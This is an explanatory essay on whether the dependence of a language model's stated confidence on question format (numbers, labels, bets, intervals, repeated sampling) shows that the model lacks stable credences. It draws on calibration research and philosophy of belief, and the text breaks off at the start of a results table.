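# Does the effect of question format on stated confidence show that language models lack stable credences?

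## Credences and the ways of asking a model how sure it is

Anyone who relies on a language model's text benefits from knowing how likely it is to be right, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers have asked this in many forms since 2022, and the same model can give very different results depending on the form. This raises the question of whether a model has any settled degree of belief behind its answers, or only a separate output for each way of asking.

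Suppose a researcher asks a model what year the Corinth Canal in Greece opened, and the model correctly answers 1893. The researcher can then measure the model's confidence in at least six ways. The results below are imaginary.

| Elicitation format | What the researcher asks for | Imaginary result |
|---|---|---|
| Number | An integer from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be correct | 95 |
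| Label | One phrase from a fixed list that runs from "certain" to "no idea" | "fairly confident" |
| Interval | A range with a 90% chance of containing the true year | 1882 to 1894 |
| Frequency | How many of 100 answers like this one would be right | 80 |
| Choice | Answer for +1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0 | pass |
| Repetition | The original question again, 20 times, each from a fresh start | 1893 in 13 of 20 |

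No single degree of belief easily fits all of these. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds two thirds. So passing suggests a probability below about 67%, and 13 out of 20 is 65%, but the stated confidence was 95%. The thirteen-year interval is also hard to reconcile with 95%, because someone that sure of 1893 could give that year alone as a 90% range.

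All six formats come from research. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses a number, five labels and a choice with the same points as in the table. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) covers intervals, on estimation problems where a 95% range should contain the truth about 95% of the time. Frequency formats come from the study of human judgement. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) describes one in which people read about a group of women who fit the same description and estimate how many are bank tellers.

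The wording also varies within a format. The number prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes a label, defining 70 as "moderately confident". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten labels, each covering a tenth of the scale. Comparing a label with a number requires converting the label to a number first. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this in two ways, using values from a survey of 123 people on social media and using how often the model was right when it gave each phrase. Part of any gap between "fairly confident" and 95 may therefore come from the conversion.

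Such a disagreement may mean that the model has no single degree of belief about 1893 and that each format produces its own result. But the same table could come from a model that has one, say 70%, and reports it badly, favouring high round figures when it writes a number and passing too readily when points are at stake. Some of the requests also differ in meaning. "Answers like this one" refers to a group, and a model could expect 80% of the group to be correct while being more confident in this particular answer. People's measured confidence also depends on the format, which makes them a useful comparison.

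### Credence, stable credence and stated confidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, as a claim about the model's own state. Philosophers disagree about whether a credence must be a real psychological state or can be a construct that an observer derives from an agent's choices.

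A stable credence stays the same when the way of asking changes but the relevant evidence does not. If a researcher shows the model an encyclopedia entry on the canal, its confidence should change. Reasoning is a harder case, because whatever a model writes about a problem becomes part of the input for what it writes next. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore separates the confidence a model gives before reasoning from the confidence it gives afterwards. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let a model begin to reason about a case, split the text into several continuations at that point, and measured confidence in each. They found that the model's inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. They distinguish the model from an instance of it, which is the model together with the text currently in its context window (the text it takes as input). A credence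 could be stable within one instance but differ between instances.

Stated confidence is how sure a model or a person says they are, in words or numbers, when asked. The 95, the 80 and "fairly confident" are examples. The pass and the 13 out of 20 are behaviour, from which the researcher infers a confidence. Format dependence is a change in measured confidence caused by the elicitation format alone. The question is whether format dependence shows that a model lacks a stable credence.

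### Token probability and sampling agreement

Two of the measures researchers use depend on how a language model produces text. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Keeling and Street give the example of "Who directed Fight Club?", for which the program might pick "David" and then "Fincher". The token probability of an answer is the probability the model assigns to that text as the next output.

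Token probability measures how likely a model is to produce a particular string of text, which can differ from its credence in the claim the text expresses. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a claim with many paraphrases can have a low probability in every one of them. "1893" and "It opened in 1893" give the same answer but divide the probability between them. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, illustrate the opposite problem with "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word follows naturally. Researchers can avoid the paraphrase problem by having the model pick a lettered option. They can also ask whether a particular answer is true and read off the probability of the token "True".

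The lottery also explains why one question can get different answers on different runs. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning. For the canal question, it is 13/20, or 0.65.

The model's credence may not be 0.65. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, distinguish the credence in an answer from the share of samples that give it. They call the idea that the two are equal "sampling faithfulness" and note that work on repeated sampling usually assumes it. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because someone who is 65% sure of 1893 and wants to be right will answer 1893 every time. Perfect agreement among samples is therefore compatible with a credence of 0.65.

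The share also depends on temperature, a setting that makes the sampling probabilities more or less even. If two one-token answers split 65 to 35 at temperature 1, they split about 78 to 22 at temperature 0.5, with no change in the model itself. Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and Ghosh and colleagues at 0.8, so even their agreement figures are not quite comparable.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

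Many studies measure the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Others measure the probability it assigns to an event or another proposition the researcher fixed in advance. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a question of the second kind, posed as of July 1, 2026, about whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models give the probability that a future stock return falls in a certain range. Smolin and Wilder used propositions about whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average.

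The numbers from the two sorts of study mean different things. A probability of 0.1 that growth exceeds 0.6% expresses the same opinion as a confidence of 0.9 in the answer "no". Confidence in one's own answer also has a minimum. Matta and colleagues write c(x, y) for the credence that y is the correct answer to question x. A rational answerer's confidence is then the largest c(x, y) over all possible answers y, which cannot be below 0.25 when there are four options.

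The difference matters for a test of stability because a model may answer 1893 when the prompt asks for its confidence as a number and 1882 when it asks for a label. The two confidences then concern different propositions, so a gap between them is not an inconsistency. Fixing the proposition removes this problem. It also removes an effect of ownership. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models express more confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user.

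Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, also distinguish two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, so it is about the model rather than the world. The canal opened in 1893, so the ideal P(True) for that answer is 1. But if the model says 1893 in only 65% of its samples, the ideal P(IK) is 0.65. If a study asks "how sure are you?" without specifying which probability it means, the model could report either.

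### Calibration, discrimination and rank correlation

Researchers can't observe a model's credence directly, so they check its confidence against whether its answers are right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the proportion of right answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rank correlation measures how similarly two formats order the same questions by confidence, on a scale from −1 to 1.

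Here are five imaginary answers, with confidence measured in two formats.

| Question | Stated number | Sampling agreement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | right |
| B | 55% | 35% | wrong |
| C | 60% | 80% | right |
| D | 65% | 50% | wrong |
| E | 70% | 95% | right |

The stated confidences average 60%, and three of the five answers are right, so they are perfectly calibrated on average. But they are no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher stated confidence in three, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Sampling agreement averages 70%, ten points above the accuracy, but every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, which gives an AUROC of 1. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.3.

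Rank correlation has an advantage in testing whether credences are stable, because it needs no conversion between scales. If one format always gave 20 points more than another, the rank correlation would still be 1, as we would expect if the model had a single credence and a constant bias in reporting it. A low correlation is harder to explain this way, although it can also arise when one format returns nearly the same figure for every question, so that its ranking carries little information. Ghosh and colleagues set 0.60 in advance as the lowest correlation they would accept from formats that measure one stable property, and the correlations between their three formats were well below that.

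Researchers measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. The result is called the expected calibration error. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) gives the bins for a model called GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Of its 1,271 answers, 979 had a probability of 90% or more, so that bin dominates the average. Those answers had an average probability of 99.1%, and 97.3% of them were right. The gap was larger for the 39 answers between 60% and 70%, of which 48.7% were right, but with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%.

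A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help a user judge which answers are right. Matta and colleagues show that a model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question would have an error of zero. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in small Qwen2.5 models, on 842 questions of which the models got 28% right. Confidence from labels, after a statistical adjustment, had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Good calibration also does not establish that a model's stated confidence reflects a credence. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

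### How asking for confidence became standard

The models in the early studies are long out of date. In May 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to attach a number or one of five words to its answers to arithmetic problems, using its actual success rate on each type of problem as the target. Two months later Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, showed that models of up to 52 billion parameters could estimate P(True) for their own answers fairly well, especially after seeing some worked examples. Both approaches needed either special training or access to token probabilities. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that researchers could simply ask chat models how confident they were. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 when confidence was measured by how often its sampled answers agreed. Xiong and colleagues tested five models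 the same year and found that their stated confidence was far too high, mostly between 80% and 100% and usually in multiples of five.

More recent evaluations have not settled on a best format. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods on four models and found that none was best everywhere. Among the methods that ask the model for its confidence, having it choose a phrase from a fixed list was the worst at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Combining five samples improved each of these methods on average. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that confidence expressed in words performed best across 80 models. But they used a second model to score the hedges in each answer, such as "probably" and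 "might", so the two studies measured confidence in words differently.

The confidence that newer models state can be a good guide to whether their answers are right. In one set of tests in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for agreement across ten samples, though agreement did slightly better for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models vary widely, however. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by its average squared distance from the truth, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

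## Theoretical arguments from shifting answers to missing credences

The imaginary model in the first table gave 95% confidence that the Corinth Canal opened in 1893, but turned down a bet that anyone more than 67% sure of the answer should accept. One can argue from this mismatch that the model has no credence about the date, as follows.

1. If a model has a stable credence in a proposition, equivalent formats will give matching answers about it.
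2. The formats are equivalent, because they ask about the same proposition and add no relevant evidence.
3. The answers do not match.
4. Therefore the model has no stable credence in that proposition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and an experiment can show that the answers do not match. The remaining questions are whether the formats are equivalent and whether a stable credence would produce matching answers.

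Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to only one proposition at a time, so a model could lack a stable credence about the canal and still have one about whether Paris is in France. The argument also allows for credences that change with the format. A model with a credence of 0.95 when it writes a number and 0.6 when points are at stake has a credence in each format, but not a stable one.

Most evaluations would not reveal a mismatch because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, most benchmarks ask for confidence with a single prompt template. Using one template assumes measurement invariance, which here means that rewording the request would not change the measurement.

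### Whether the formats are equivalent

Two formats are equivalent only if they concern the same proposition, supply the same evidence and call for the same attitude. The proposition can change unnoticed, as the frequency format illustrates, so researchers need to state it in full every time.

It is harder to keep the evidence the same, because a request for confidence can be informative. A version of this problem arises for the betting interpretation of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, which identifies a person's degree of belief with the odds at which they would bet. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* argues that how likely someone thinks a proposition is may differ from how likely they think it would be if they were offered a bet on it and took it. Suppose a pianist is 90% sure of playing a piece without a mistake, but knows that having money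 at stake would be unnerving. If a friend offers a large bet on the performance, the pianist might bet only at odds that correspond to 70%, without being inconsistent.

A bet can change what a model should conclude about the year a canal opened, even though it can't change the year itself. A prompt that deducts two points for a wrong answer resembles an exam with trick questions, and a model that has learned from such exams might reasonably trust the obvious answer less. If so, the model had different evidence when it answered 95 than when it passed.

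Different question formats may also measure different attitudes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* concludes that the confidence models report depends more on their commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right. If a stated number reflects commitment and a choice of gamble reflects probability, the two can easily differ, just as a football fan can be devoted to a team and expect it to lose.

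Some confidence formats disrupt question answering itself. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave eight small open models 524 trivia questions and asked for confidence in two formats, a number from 0 to 100 and one of ten categories. The category format reduced accuracy to below 5% in six of the seven instruction-tuned models. Comparing confidence across the two formats would mean little for those six models, because the format also changed how they answered the questions.

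Models have one advantage over people as subjects for this kind of test. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. A researcher can therefore try every format on effectively identical copies, whereas a person remembers the previous question. The remaining differences come from the prompts. Researchers can make these differences small but can't eliminate them, because two formats can't have exactly the same text.

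### How one credence can give different responses

Suppose the formats are equivalent. Would a stable credence then give matching answers? A simple measurement model helps to answer this:

r_f = g_f(c) + e

Here c is the credence and r_f is the response in format f. The function g_f converts credences into responses in that format and never decreases as the credence increases. It covers every systematic habit of reporting, such as a preference for high round numbers. The last term, e, is random error that averages zero.

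In this model, a stable credence gives matching answers only if g_f is the same in every format and there is no error. Having a stable credence does not guarantee either condition. The table gives an example with three questions on which a language model has credences of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

| Question | Credence | Rescaled response | Response with a ceiling | Reversed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
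| X | 0.55 | 82 | 95 | 75 |
| Y | 0.70 | 88 | 95 | 60 |
| Z | 0.90 | 96 | 95 | 90 |

The rescaled responses follow the rule g(c) = 60 + 40c. All of them are too high, but they keep the questions in the right order, and anyone who knew the rule could recover the credences exactly. A shift of this kind is therefore no evidence against a stable credence. The matching order isn't strong evidence for one either, since the answers in both formats could depend on something else, such as how often a topic appears in the training text.

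In practice, researchers know neither the rule nor the credences, which limits what they can learn from stated confidence alone. If they squared every credence and adjusted g_f to compensate, they would predict the same responses. They can therefore infer from the responses that the credence for Y is higher than the credence for X, but not that Y's credence is 0.70. To determine the number, they need other evidence, such as choices with known payoffs.

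A ceiling also removes the order. If a format turns every credence above one half into 95, its responses don't show which of X, Y and Z the model is surest of, so a low correlation with another format isn't evidence of a missing credence. Cacioli found such a ceiling in the numeric format, where the numbers given by seven instruction-trained models barely varied. All seven failed a test of whether their numbers could separate right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of the tokens they produced explained less than 1% of the variation in those numbers, but there was little variation to explain. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), on how models revise probabilities, describes a related pattern in which answers to direct requests for a single probability tend to cluster at the two ends of the scale, and reasoning models rarely give values in the middle.

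A reversal is more serious, because no function that rises with the credence can turn 0.55 into 75 and 0.70 into 60. If the model has these credences, something other than g_f must have affected the responses, possibly just random error. Suppose responses in one format match the credences on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. A single response to X will then exceed a single response to Y about 24% of the time. If the researcher averages 25 responses to each question, the chance of a reversal falls to about 1 in 5,000.

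A reversal that survives this averaging rules out a single credence with purely random error. Defenders of a single credence can still add a term to the measurement model for other factors that influence the effect of format, such as the length of the question or the fame of the topic. But if they allow a separate adjustment for every question in every format, the model will fit any data. They need to say in advance what the adjustment depends on, and then predict which other questions will switch order between formats.

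### Unreliable measures and low correlations

Random error also lowers the correlation between formats, even when both track the same quantity. The size of the effect depends on each format's reliability, which is the share of variation in its answers that comes from real differences in the quantity. If credences vary across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a format adds errors with a standard deviation of about 17 points, its reliability is about 0.25.

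The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the consequence in 1904. Suppose that two measures, x and y, have errors unrelated to each other and to the quantities they measure. The errors do nothing, on average, to make x and y rise and fall together, but they do make each measure more spread out. A correlation is the joint variation of two measures divided by the product of their spreads, so the errors shrink it:

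observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If two formats measure the same credence and differ only through random error, their true correlation is 1. But if each has a reliability of 0.25, their observed correlation is √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25. Someone who saw only this figure might wrongly conclude that the formats had almost nothing in common. If both reliabilities were 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.25 would imply a true correlation of about 0.28, so random error would explain little of the shortfall from 1.

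This affects how to read a fixed threshold, such as the correlation of 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues set for their formats. Two equally reliable measures of the same quantity can reach that correlation only if each has a reliability of at least 0.60. A lower correlation could mean that the formats measure different things or that at least one of them is noisy. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only a guide for rank correlations, but noise lowers both.

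Researchers usually estimate reliability by taking the same measurement twice, but this can mislead with language models. Cacioli had the models always output their most probable token, so a second run would repeat the first exactly and suggest a reliability of 1. Rewording the question slightly each time gives a better estimate. The two formats can also share errors, which violates the formula's assumption that their errors are unrelated. If long questions lower the confidence a model states in both words and numbers, the correlation between the two will overstate how well they track a credence.

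A more modest version of the argument treats a mismatch as evidence rather than proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often a mismatch would occur without a stable credence than with one. Some invented percentages illustrate why the kind of mismatch matters more than whether one occurs. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that a model has a stable credence, and expects some mismatch in 90% of models without one and 80% of models with one. Finding a mismatch would lower the probability only to 47%. If repeatable reversals occurred in 50% of models without a stable credence and 10% of models with one, finding such a reversal would lower the probability from 50% to 17%.

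### What a credence has to be

Whether a mismatch counts against a credence also depends on what credences are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, review the main theories of belief and argue that nearly all of them allow "language agents", systems that combine a language model with written memories and plans, to have beliefs. Language agents are an easier case than a model by itself because their memory files contain sentences that record what they have observed. The theories also need to be extended somewhat to cover degrees of belief.

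Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content and the right causal powers. A credence would also need a degree. This mentalist view treats credences as real psychological states that help to cause behaviour, and it is compatible with a great deal of format dependence. A model could have a definite internal confidence that its stated numbers reflect inaccurately, just as a car has a definite speed even if its speedometer is faulty. But if the representation had no effect on the model's answers in any format or on its other behaviour, there would be little reason to call it a credence.

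Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds a distinction between states that a system holds in the background and states that are active at a given moment. In a neural network, the weights (the fixed numbers that training produces) would encode a background belief, and the activations (the temporary values the network computes for a particular input) would encode an active judgement. The weights stay the same when the researcher changes the question format, but this does not show that the model has a stable credence about the canal, because the weights are the same for every prompt on every subject. For the credence to be stable, the judgement that the weights produce about the canal would have to stay the same across formats.

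Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. For a credence of 0.7, the pattern might include stating about 70%, accepting bets that are favorable if the probability is above two thirds, and checking the answer when a mistake would have serious consequences. A model's responses to different formats would then be part of its credence, so disagreement among them does more to undermine the claim that it has one than it would for a representationalist. One odd format would be a small flaw in the pattern, but if most formats disagreed, there might be no fact about which number the model's credence is. Eric Schwitzgebel, who includes dispositions to have conscious experiences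 in the pattern, treats partial matches as borderline cases of belief. On his view, a system without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer, however consistent its answers.

For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs makes good sense of its behaviour. A model can therefore have a credence that a few of its answers don't match, as long as that credence, together with some simple reporting habits, still gives the best overall account of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder test whether a single inferred belief predicts responses to new prompts, which fits this view well. Interpretationists disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use. Chalmers notes that Davidson allowed only behaviour, whereas David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the system. Someone who follows Lewis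 could use a model's activations to decide whether its stated 95% confidence or its choice to pass better reflects its credence.

The least flexible theory is the behaviourism common in economics, which derives credences from preferences. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain conditions, exactly one credence function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. A stated 95% isn't a choice, so on this theory its conflict with the model's decision to pass is irrelevant. But if the model passed on one gamble and accepted another that described the same payoffs in different words, its preferences would be inconsistent, and no credence function would represent them exactly.

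Some philosophers think that every attempt to define degrees of belief through bets or preferences fails, so they treat the concept as primitive. Its content then comes from its role in the best theory of rational belief and decision. On this view, no question format measures credence by definition, so the theory must explain why answers differ between formats.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

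Keeling and Street defend a semantic, a metaphysical and an epistemic claim. The semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street deny that these attributions are shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute credences about films and capital cities as well as about the next word. They also deny that researchers only want useful numbers, because many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. If researchers did only want useful numbers, format dependence would be an engineering problem and would not undermine their claims.

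Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence was inconclusive as of 2024. They set aside models' own reports because models learn in training to imitate human language. A better argument would be that credences best explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated environment, but learned patterns in text might explain the same abilities. Researchers can also use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street reply that this information might be part of some attitude other than belief, and that even a belief-like representation might not come in degrees.

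The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, existing methods may fail to detect them. The authors' treatment of token probabilities shows the difficulty. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the canal opened in 1893, and the model's next-token probabilities are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.14 for other ways of agreeing, 0.16 for "No" and its equivalents, 0.15 for "Probably" and 0.05 for irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three rules for converting such probabilities into a credence:

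- Taking the probability of "Yes" gives 0.50 but ignores the synonyms.
- Adding the synonyms gives 0.64 but counts the probability of irrelevant words against the proposition.
- Dividing the total for agreement by the total for agreement and denial gives 0.80 but ignores "Probably", which also expresses an opinion.

Even one set of probabilities yields three different figures. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of the word "Probably" with the degree of belief the word expresses. The probabilities also change when the wording changes from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and any rule that used only one wording would be arbitrary. Keeling and Street have similar doubts about repeated sampling, whose results depend on settings such as temperature.

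This scepticism weakens the argument from format dependence as much as it weakens confident claims that models have credences. If the methods don't track credences, disagreement among them can't show that credences are missing. But Keeling and Street set a demanding standard, because they mostly look for a rule that makes a credence exactly equal to some measurement. A measurement can be informative without equalling the credence, as the rescaled responses to X, Y and Z were. They object to stated confidence, for example, because chance affects which number the model outputs, but they accept that averaging many responses reduces this problem. They also suggest that sampling from the model's full range of tokens at a temperature of 1 would stop the sampling settings from distorting the results. They still find no positive reason to think that the distribution of answers reflects a credence.

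### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

The usual way to get honest probabilities from people is to pay them according to their accuracy, but a model can't receive money, and money might not be an incentive for it. Researchers can, however, read and alter all of a model's internal activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like.

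- Accuracy: the beliefs that a researcher decodes from the representation are mostly true on subjects the model should know about. For credences, the researcher would score them with a rule under which honest probabilities do best on average.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning.
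- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model draws on the representation to produce its output, in a way that suits a belief.

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Meeting only one criterion is not enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method that had found apparent beliefs by looking for accuracy alone. It was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% after they added sentences containing "not". The method had found something that correlated with truth in simple sentences. Coherence alone is also not enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be roughly coherent too.

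Coherence is the criterion closest to stability, but it applies to what researchers decode from the activations, not to what the model writes. A model could write 95 in one format, write 80 in another and decline the gamble, yet still meet the criterion if the decoded credence was 0.7 each time. Format dependence becomes relevant under the use criterion. If the representation plays the role of a credence, artificially raising it should make the model state a higher number and accept more gambles. A representation that affected only the number would look more like part of a reporting habit.

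Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation, but hesitate to require it across changes in training. They also point out that philosophers agree much less about constraints on how beliefs change than about constraints on beliefs at one moment.

### Rival conclusions from a real mismatch

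Suppose a mismatch is large and repeatable, and the formats are as close to equivalent as researchers can make them. At least five different conclusions are possible.

The most sceptical explanation is that the model has no credence in the proposition, and that each response comes from habits specific to its format. The 95 would reflect how people usually write percentages, and the pass would reflect how cautiously people write about penalties. If this is right, correlations between formats should be close to zero even after correction for reliability, and responses in five formats should not help predict the response in a sixth. Correlations well above zero would count against this explanation, though they could still come from a shared cue, such as the fame of the topic. To test for this, researchers would need to vary the cue while keeping the evidence for the answer fixed.

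A less drastic possibility is that the language model has a single credence, perhaps 0.7, and reports it badly. To test this with the measurement model, researchers could estimate g_f for each format on history questions, then use it to predict the language model's gambles on chemistry questions from its stated numbers. If the predictions held, and changing one internal signal shifted the responses in every format, a single badly reported credence would be a good explanation. Repeatable reversals that no one could predict in advance would count against it.

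The credence could also be imprecise: a range, such as 0.6 to 0.95, from which each format picks out a different point. The range itself could still be stable, so imprecision does not imply instability. Suppose researchers let the model buy or sell a ticket worth one point if the canal opened in 1893. An agent with a credence of exactly 0.7 will buy at any price below 0.7 and sell at any price above it. On one common view of imprecise credences, an agent with the wider range will buy only below 0.6, sell only above 0.95, and decline to trade in between. A wide gap between the model's buying and selling prices that narrowed as evidence arrived would favour imprecision. Imprecision would be the wrong explanation if the model traded readily around 0.95 in one format and around 0.6 in another.

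That pattern would suggest several credences, each tied to a context. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. She is not unsure about the beard, since she hesitates in neither task. Calling her confused is too vague, because a second witness with the two faces swapped would be equally confused but behave differently. Elga and Rayo represent her with an access table, which lists the information available to her in each kind of situation. For the canal model, the table might contain a credence of 0.95 for writing numbers and 0.6 for gambles.

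Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) turns this into a theory of decision. Each row of the table contains a credence function that obeys the laws of probability, and a rational agent maximises expected utility according to the row for its current situation. A fully coherent agent has a table with only one row. The theory would fit a language model whose probabilities were coherent and reliable within each format but differed between formats. The main danger is that a table with enough rows can describe any behaviour. Elga and Rayo accept that dividing situations very finely would reduce the table to a mere list of dispositions, and they ask for rows broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Fragmentation would therefore gain support if a few rows, such as one for describing and one for acting, correctly predicted responses in formats not yet tried.

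A mind's access to information can vary without the mind having separate states of belief. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an alternative account based on how a mind processes its representations. A language model might have one store of information about the canal but do more with it when a prompt mentions a penalty. If so, giving the model more room to reason before every response should bring its answers in the different formats closer together, which need not happen if it has separate credences.

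Finally, the model might have no opinion about the canal until it is prompted, and construct a credence only then. Whether this differs from having a credence all along depends on the theory of credence. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which some people who order a book care only that it arrives quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it on demand. Similarly, a dispositionalist can be indifferent to whether a model stores its credence or computes it, though a representationalist who looks for a stored state cannot. A credence constructed on the spot can also be stable, just as a calculator works out 17 × 23 afresh each time and always gets 391.

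A credence that a model constructs when asked is unstable if it depends on incidental features of the request. Researchers can test for this by asking for a numerical confidence and offering a gamble in the same conversation, and varying which comes first. A model with a single credence and fixed reporting habits would state 95% and decline the gamble in either order. If the model instead constructs its credence in response to the first request and then keeps it, the order will matter. It might state 95% and then accept the gamble when asked for the number first, but decline the gamble and then state 60% when offered the gamble first. A model with a stored credence could show a similar pattern if it tended to keep its answers consistent or treated its earlier response as evidence. An internal signal that predicted both responses before either request would favour the stored credence.

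## Experiments that change the words or the number scale

The most direct test for format dependence is to ask one model the same questions several times and change only the form of the reply. Ghosh and colleagues did this with replies in the form of a number, a label and a choice. They fixed their hypotheses and pass thresholds before they saw the results, so they could not choose thresholds to suit the data.

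### A number, a label and a choice

The five models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Four were chat models trained to follow instructions, and the fifth was a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Three of the six question sets tested factual recall. One covered popular subjects, another covered obscure subjects, and the third was a benchmark designed to elicit wrong answers from models. The other three sets tested reasoning, one with grade-school arithmetic, one with easier mathematics problems and one with harder ones. Each model got 500 questions from each set, for a total of 15,000 across the five models.

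The numbers ran from 0 to 100, and the five labels ran from "certain" to "no idea". The choice between answering and passing used the same points as the canal example, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. All three rank correlations were far below the 0.60 that the researchers required.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.126 |
| Number and choice | −0.069 |
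| Label and choice | +0.247 |

The numbers barely predict which questions got the most confident labels. The small negative figure means that, if anything, the models passed slightly more often on questions where they had stated higher numbers. The conversion of labels to numbers can't explain these results, because rank correlations don't depend on it.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the labels with two measures that don't involve asking about confidence. One was sampling agreement across ten answers to each question. The other was a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations, before the model began to answer, whether the ten sampled answers would vary more than usual. The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to the probe's predictions (rank correlation 0.086), while the probe and the samples agreed moderately in most combinations of model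 and question set. Some of that agreement was expected because the probe was trained to predict variation among samples.

On the 842 questions for which all three measures were available, the probe's results fell between those of the labels and the samples.

| Measure | Calibration error | Resolution | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
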